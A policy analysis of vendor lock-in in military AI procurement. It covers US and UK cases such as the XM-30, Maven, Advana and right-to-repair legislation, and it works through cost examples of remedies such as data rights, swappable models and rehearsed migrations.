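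The Army showed good judgement with the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle with AI-assisted targeting. GAO reports that the Army received proposals to license the AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licensing it for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the vehicles. Army officials rejected the price and looked for a cheaper form of licence. They were able to work out what the fleet would cost, and they could refuse because the Army did not yet depend on the software.

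Maven's officials tested competing products by giving several vendors small contracts before committing to larger ones. A ministry that has signed a long contract with one firm will find this harder to do, unless it sets aside money to test alternatives.

Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited capacity to oversee AI because it mostly rents the technology. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the government began to shed its ability to develop technology and manage purchases. They recommend accepting higher initial costs and rebuilding expertise inside government, especially in handling data. The history is a reasonable warning, but renting does not by itself prevent a ministry from learning. Maven's imagery team got better at judging vendors while still buying from them.

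Staff cuts are a more direct threat. DOT&E, the test office that reported the faults in the F-35's software, lost many civilian staff after Hegseth ordered it to shrink in May 2025. It was overseeing 173 weapons programmes at the time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining officers had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

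The office also depended on a contractor. When work stopped on one of its support contracts, its access to test data was disrupted for about two months. A ministry that wants to judge its vendors independently should probably store the test results where its own staff can reach them.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' costs, had similar trouble in 2025. It repeatedly asked for exemptions from the hiring freeze to recruit auditors, including 40 in August. The agency warned that disruption to audits could lead to financial losses, and it obtained some exemptions, according to GAO's study of the workforce. The earlier finding that competent purchasing offices have fewer delays and overruns suggests that losing such people will cost money, although that study covered services and construction, not AI.

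Since April 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award. A 2025 parliamentary inquiry cited by CSIS found that AI experts had limited influence on purchasing decisions. If few experts are available, a faster process gives each of them more products to assess in less time. The ministry has developed a course called "How to buy AI" and in March 2025 took its first recruits into a programme for officers who buy experimental technology. CSIS doubts that these measures can keep up with the expected volume of purchases.

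### Running a system without being able to change it

The Pentagon could operate Advana, its data platform for finance, logistics and planning, but relied on a contractor to change it. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reports that the Pentagon started Advana in 2021 and gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $674 million contract to expand and maintain it. Within a year the platform was helping American troops track supplies to Ukraine, and by 2023 it had more than 72,000 users. The Pentagon would have found it very hard to hire enough engineers of its own to expand the platform that quickly.

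Use of Advana outgrew what its design could support. In June 2024 the AI office paused development to strengthen the underlying design, and soon afterwards it proposed a ten-year arrangement, worth up to $15 billion, to bring in more firms. The office then began to lose the people it needed for the work. One defence official said that the number of contractor staff had fallen by 80 per cent. The office also lost nearly 60 per cent of its own workers, including two senior architects, though it is unclear whether that figure covers the whole office or only the Advana team. The upgrades fell behind schedule, and in July 2025 the Pentagon put the ten-year plan on hold.

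Officials told Defense One that new contractors could not simply take over. Connecting a new data source can require months of security checks, and someone has to know where the department keeps its data and what the data mean. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one official said. A ministry therefore needs some experts of its own just to use the outside engineers it pays for.

Some officials blamed the loss of contractor staff on the Pentagon's cancellation of consulting contracts, while a person familiar with the matter blamed normal changes between contracts. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". Most of the critics were anonymous. Government and contractor staff left at about the same time, so it is unclear from this case which loss did more damage.

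Booz Allen's contract ran until early 2027, so it was still in force while all this happened. A long contract guarantees a legal relationship, but the number of engineers on the work depends on what the ministry orders each year. A ministry that signs a long contract to secure scarce skills should check that it commits the vendor to keeping particular people or roles on the work.

A lasting relationship with a vendor does help when a system needs changing. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's study said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. Engineers who have worked with the same users and data for years should give better service than newcomers. Better service is a stronger reason for a long contract than access to a particular model, which may be out of date within months.

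The ministry can keep some freedom to make changes by owning its data. Officials from several established programmes advised the government to prioritise owning data over buying algorithms. With its own labelled images, a ministry can pay another firm to train a new model. Maven's officials found even data ownership difficult to arrange. They met for two days with lawyers, programme managers and contracting staff to discuss which rights to ask for, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

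### Keeping other suppliers within reach

Many obstacles to leaving a supplier come from licence terms that nobody examined closely. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) looked at restrictive licences in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and at six of their IT projects. Officials from all three services had come across such licences. Some vendors charged extra for running their software on another company's cloud, and others allowed it to run only on certain clouds. One vendor sold a widely used program only as part of a bundle.

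Staff at two of the six projects had noticed such restrictions but had neither analysed the effects nor planned how to reduce them. The other four reported no effects, possibly because they had set up their software in the cloud from the start. None of the six had a proper process for finding and dealing with the problem. The Pentagon's chief information officer planned to issue guidance by the end of June 2026, and GAO lists its recommendation as open.

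A similar GAO audit of six civilian agencies found one that had to pay to regain ownership of its own data when a contract ended. A contractor had moved the data into a vendor's cloud. One sentence in the original contract could have prevented this, but someone had to know to include it. The central team behind an enterprise agreement should be better placed to notice when such a term is missing, as it is to compare prices.

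A ministry also needs other firms that are willing to bid. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, asked American AI companies what they thought of the Pentagon as a customer. Bowne invited 370 firms whose products could have military uses to take a 73-question survey, and senior staff at 111 completed it. Bowne then interviewed 15 to find out the reasons for their views.

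The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred contracts they could negotiate, that the Pentagon awarded quickly, and that let them work with users and revise the product as they went. They disliked fixed requirements and regulations with no commercial equivalent. Bowne concludes that contract law and purchasing practice are among the biggest obstacles to bringing such firms into defence work.

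If those obstacles keep firms out, the Pentagon has fewer alternatives when a contract ends. That inference is reasonable, but the study did not test it, because it recorded opinions and did not count bids. The firms volunteered to take part, and about 77 per cent had already carried out a Pentagon contract. Companies that had given up on defence work may have ignored the invitation, so the survey could understate the problem. Bowne did the research between 2019 and early 2023, before the Pentagon began buying general-purpose models from the largest AI companies.

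Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", agreements exempt from most of the standard purchasing rules. The Pentagon used them in July 2025 for its agreements with Anthropic and three other leading AI companies. They can attract firms that would refuse an ordinary contract, though GAO warns that they may reduce accountability and transparency. The four agreements are also weak evidence about access for smaller companies, and about 84 per cent of the firms in Bowne's survey were small enough to count as small businesses in defence contracting.

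A long contract spares the ministry and the contractor the trouble of frequent competitions, but it also gives new firms fewer chances to bid and officials less practice at running a competition. After ten years, few of the officials who ran the last one may still work at the ministry.

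## Which attempts to reduce dependence have worked

Ministries have tried to preserve their ability to switch suppliers by buying rights, setting technical standards and using several firms at once. The best results so far came from asking for technical data while the supplier could still lose the sale. The US Army got full technical data for the Stryker's new gun by giving bidders credit for offering it, and the Navy got the same for its last F/A-18s. GAO found that a programme has few options left once a system is in service. Most of the remedies for AI are newer. Replacing the model has had one large public test, the removal of Claude, and the other remedies are still largely proposals.

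### Buying data rights early, or an option on them

Since 2019, Pentagon policy has required programmes to plan which intellectual property they will need over a system's whole life, and a team of specialists advises them. But the plans have been weak. None of the completed plans in GAO's 2025 study covered everything the policy requires, and some programmes could not give GAO enough information about their contracts to determine what data they had received.

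A priced option suits a ministry that can't predict its needs. Take an invented case in which a bidder will sell full rights to a platform's data connectors for 30 million as part of the original contract. The ministry could instead pay 3 million for the right to buy them later at 32 million. If it does neither, it will face a price of 90 million once it depends on the supplier. With a 40 per cent chance of needing the rights, the expected costs are:

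- buying now: 30 million
- taking the option: 3 + 0.4 × 32 = 15.8 million
- waiting: 0.4 × 90 = 36 million

Buying the rights at once is better than buying an option on them only if the chance of needing them is above 27/32, or about 84 per cent. For AI, the option should cover whichever release is in use when the ministry exercises it, because rights to the first year's connectors would be worth little by the sixth year.

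Options are easy to lose because many expire, and the ministry has to remember to use them and have the money ready. It also needs to know what a fair price is, and in 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon was short of people who could value intellectual property. A supplier that has sold the rights can still keep some control by delivering poor documentation or by employing the engineers who understand the software.

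Rights to data help only if the people who need them know they exist. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade*, an opinion article, cites CSIS for the point that the Pentagon has no central electronic store for such data, so several services have bought the same rights without realising it. The article uses this as an argument against giving the Pentagon more data, but it seems a better argument for building a catalogue.

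### Modular open systems

A modular open system consists of parts that connect through published interfaces, so another firm can replace one part without redesigning the rest. The United States has required such designs, as far as practicable, in new major weapons programmes since 2019.

GAO reviewed 20 weapons programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (January 2025) and found that 14 had used modular design to at least some extent. Others pointed to the extra cost and time of the design work. The programmes had not formally compared the costs with the benefits, because Pentagon policy did not explicitly require it. So there is decent evidence that programmes adopt modular designs, but not that the designs have saved them money.

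The approach reduces dependence on the suppliers of individual parts, such as a sensor, an application or an AI model, but not on the owner of the platform those parts plug into. The owner can also weaken the approach by offering attractive functions that work only outside the standard interface.

A rule that Hegseth announced in November 2025 requires contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme, according to *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026). The rule has a similar gap, because a platform company could comply by lining up two suppliers of chips or models and still be the ministry's only source for the platform.

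### The right to repair

Right-to-repair measures would give the armed forces the manuals, tools and data to fix equipment themselves or hire someone else to do it. In 2025 Hegseth directed the Army to obtain the necessary rights "in all existing contracts and… all new contracts", as quoted in POGO's *The Right-to-Repair for the United States Military*. The rights are easier to obtain in new contracts, because a firm must agree to change an existing contract and can ask for payment.

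The order covered only the Army, and a later secretary could withdraw it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, uses this point to argue for legislation, which would be enforceable. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps' second most senior officer complained in a letter that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues. The Army's policy never applied to the Marines, so this complaint isn't evidence that it failed. A fair test would be how many existing contracts the Army has changed and how much it paid to change them.

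In 2025, both chambers of Congress put right-to-repair provisions in their versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but negotiators took most of them out, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*. The final bill instead required the Pentagon to audit its contracts for missing data rights and decide whether the law or the contracts were at fault, a House committee spokesperson said in Fox News' *Trump-backed military right to repair plan stripped from Congress’ final defense bill*. If officials often failed to use rights the law already offered, better purchasing would help more than a stronger law.

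The right-to-repair provisions returned in the House Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, which the committee adopted by 44 votes to 12, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Under an amendment described by National Security Journal (2026), the Pentagon would get government-purpose rights to technical data and software by default, unless the contractor provided evidence against this. To get that broader licence now, an office has to challenge the restrictions the contractor claims.

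The Senate committee's version of the FY2027 defense authorization bill would widen access to repair materials, hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming restrictions, and let the military hire other repair firms in wartime, according to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026).

The full House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The Senate failed to bring its bill to the floor, and by 18 September the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text, according to POGO (2026). Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, thought in July that a repair provision would probably survive. The issue was still contentious in late October, according to Jovovic (2026) in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*. The previous year's provisions disappeared during negotiation.

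Industry's main objection is that the legislation would discourage investment. Many defence technologies also have commercial uses, and firms paid to develop them. ITIF's *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) argues that firms have less reason to spend their own money if the government can pass the data to competitors. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also called the legislation "a solution in search of a problem", which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own survey, in which half the programmes reported harmful gaps. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair* dismissed the industry's warnings as "unproven conjectures". Some intellectual property scholars told Robertson that the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets.

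The objection is sound in principle, but nobody in this exchange has quantified it. POGO cites a GAO finding that contractors sometimes deliberately bid low to profit from sustainment later. A ministry with repair rights should therefore expect higher purchase prices, and it gains only if its savings over the system's life exceed the price increase.

The objection is stronger for commercial AI. A software firm that earns most of its money from businesses can decline to sell to the ministry, whereas a maker of armoured vehicles has few other customers. Repair rights would also help the ministry less. They could let an army repair the software inside its vehicles, but it has no copy of a platform that runs on the supplier's servers.

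### What the 2026 presidential memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with firms, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They had until early October to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

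These orders bind agencies and affect suppliers only through the terms agencies write into contracts, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) anticipates.

A firm can easily comply with the rule against interference if its model is installed on government computers, as Claude was. If the model runs on the firm's own servers, the firm can still stop it whatever it has promised, so an agency that took the rule literally would have to require installed copies.

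The memorandum addresses sudden interruption much better than slow dependence. It does not require exportable data or help in leaving a platform. An agency may keep an offending supplier under a waiver of up to one year, and the memorandum does not specify whether the agency could renew it. NAVSEA estimated that it would need at least three years to leave Microsoft's cloud, so for an agency that dependent on its supplier, the waiver would expire about two years too soon.

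### Remedies for AI, layer by layer

| Remedy | What it frees | What it costs | How a vendor could keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several model suppliers | The model | Testing and approving each model | Own the platform that connects them |
| Government-held test set | The ministry's judgement of quality | Collecting, labelling and refreshing examples | Obtain the examples and train on them |
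| Fixed versions and rollback | The timing of updates | Storage, and older models that drift | Make the next platform release incompatible |
| Exportable data and ontology | The data layer | Documentation and regular trial exports | Export the records without the rules |
| Open-weight model on government computers | The model and where it runs | Computers, engineers and security work | Be the only firm able to adapt it |
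| Rehearsed migration | Whichever layer the ministry rehearses | Staff time and a second system | Charge for help, or withhold it |

The ministry could keep a test set of, say, 5,000 labelled images that no supplier has seen and run every new release on it. If a release finds more trucks than the last one but misses more rocket launchers, the ministry has grounds to refuse it. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, using their own experts or outside evaluators they trust.

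Goussac and Boulanin make three recommendations that would help reduce dependence. They say states should build their legal duties and policy commitments on military AI into procurement from the requirements stage onwards. States should also publish what they expect of suppliers, such as acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI so that each doesn't have to work out the same problems alone. The recommendations are meant to promote lawful and responsible use rather than make switching suppliers cheaper, but rival firms could also use published standards to see what they have to match. These are proposals, and Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states are carrying out their existing commitments.

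A ministry that "pins" a model keeps one version in service until it decides to change. A right to roll back lets it return to the earlier version after a bad update, but to do so it needs the old model file, the instructions written for that model, and a platform release that still works with it. Pinning is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release, though a unit could run the new version alongside the old one until it trusts the results.

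In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that the state own the software layer that sends tasks to models, applies limits, keeps logs and requires human approval. Commercial models would be replaceable parts that would have to return answers in a common format. A check at this layer could, for example, reject a new model's answer if it gave local time instead of universal time. Wei and Shu also suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

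Wei and Shu state that their paper is conceptual, and they did not build or test a system. They derive the design from their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, and keep its workings secret, so readers can't check whether it would do what they expect. If a contractor writes the state's layer and keeps the code, the ministry will also depend on that contractor for the layer.

A data export that lists vehicles and their positions is useful, but it may leave out the rule that classifies some of them as threats, the record of who changed that rule, or the workflow that warns a convoy. The contract should require exports to include all of these. The ministry can then test this every few months by loading an export into another system and seeing what is missing.

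**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so a ministry can download a model, run it on its own computers and retrain it. The developer can't withdraw the copy or raise its price. The ministry takes on the testing and upkeep, and may get a less capable model. Bright and colleagues cite a 2022 Pentagon memorandum on open-source software that warns that a buyer can still become locked in if only a few specialists understand the version it uses.

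Bright and colleagues, who include the chief technology officer of a Navy engineering centre, give the most detailed plan for combining these remedies. They recommend software containers, a common file format for models, contract clauses on export and migration help, and quarterly migration exercises after about 18 months of preparation. They would also require firms to hand over the code and weights of any model trained on government data, with unlimited rights. A firm might agree to this for a small vehicle-recognition model built for one army, but if it were adapting its general-purpose model, it would be giving away its main product.

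The paper claims that its case studies demonstrate independence from vendors at operational scale. The strongest case is a series of Pentagon experiments that joined more than 50 data sources, with systems from several vendors available over 99.5 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and no organisation leaves a vendor in any of the cases. The experiments are evidence that several firms' products can work together, which is necessary but not sufficient for replacing one of them.

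In one case outside defence, the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than Google's would have cost, because it expected switching to Google to cost even more.

### Three models on one platform

A hypothetical ministry has three approved AI models on one firm's proprietary platform, and any of the three can do the work. Its contracts have three years left. Changing the main model would cost 3 million for testing and rewriting instructions, while changing the platform would cost 120 million. Under the earlier formula, the most each supplier can charge is a rival's fee plus the switching cost divided by the years remaining.

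| Layer | Rival's yearly fee | Cost of changing | Highest yearly fee | Excess over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| Platform | 60 | 120 | 100 | 40 |

*All amounts in millions.*

The ministry has removed almost all of the model companies' power over price. If one model company withdrew, the other two could take over its work within days. The platform company can still charge two-thirds more than its rival, and if it withdrew, all three models would stop receiving data. Adding a fourth model would not reduce the ministry's dependence on the platform company, which could charge for connecting it.

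Remedies aimed at the platform reduce some parts of the 120 million and leave others alone.

| Part of the platform's switching cost | Now | With remedies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting data feeds | 40 | 15 | Documented connectors that the ministry may reuse |
| Rebuilding the ontology and workflows | 35 | 15 | Tested exports that include the rules |
| Running both platforms side by side | 20 | 5 | Rehearsed migration |
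| Retraining users | 15 | 15 | None |
| New security approval | 10 | 10 | None |
| Total | 120 | 60 | |

*All amounts in millions.*

The maximum platform fee falls from 100 million to 80 million a year. If the remedies cost 8 million a year, the ministry's net gain is up to 12 million. The gain is only 2 million if the platform company's costs are 60 million and the two sides settle halfway between those costs and the maximum fee. Eliminating the cost of changing models would save at most 1 million a year.

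The amounts are guesses, but a ministry can replace some of them with measurements. A rehearsal that only swaps models would leave out nearly all of the cost. In a better one, the ministry would move ten typical data feeds, part of the ontology and one unit's users to a second platform, and time the work. It could then compare its own estimate with the supplier's.
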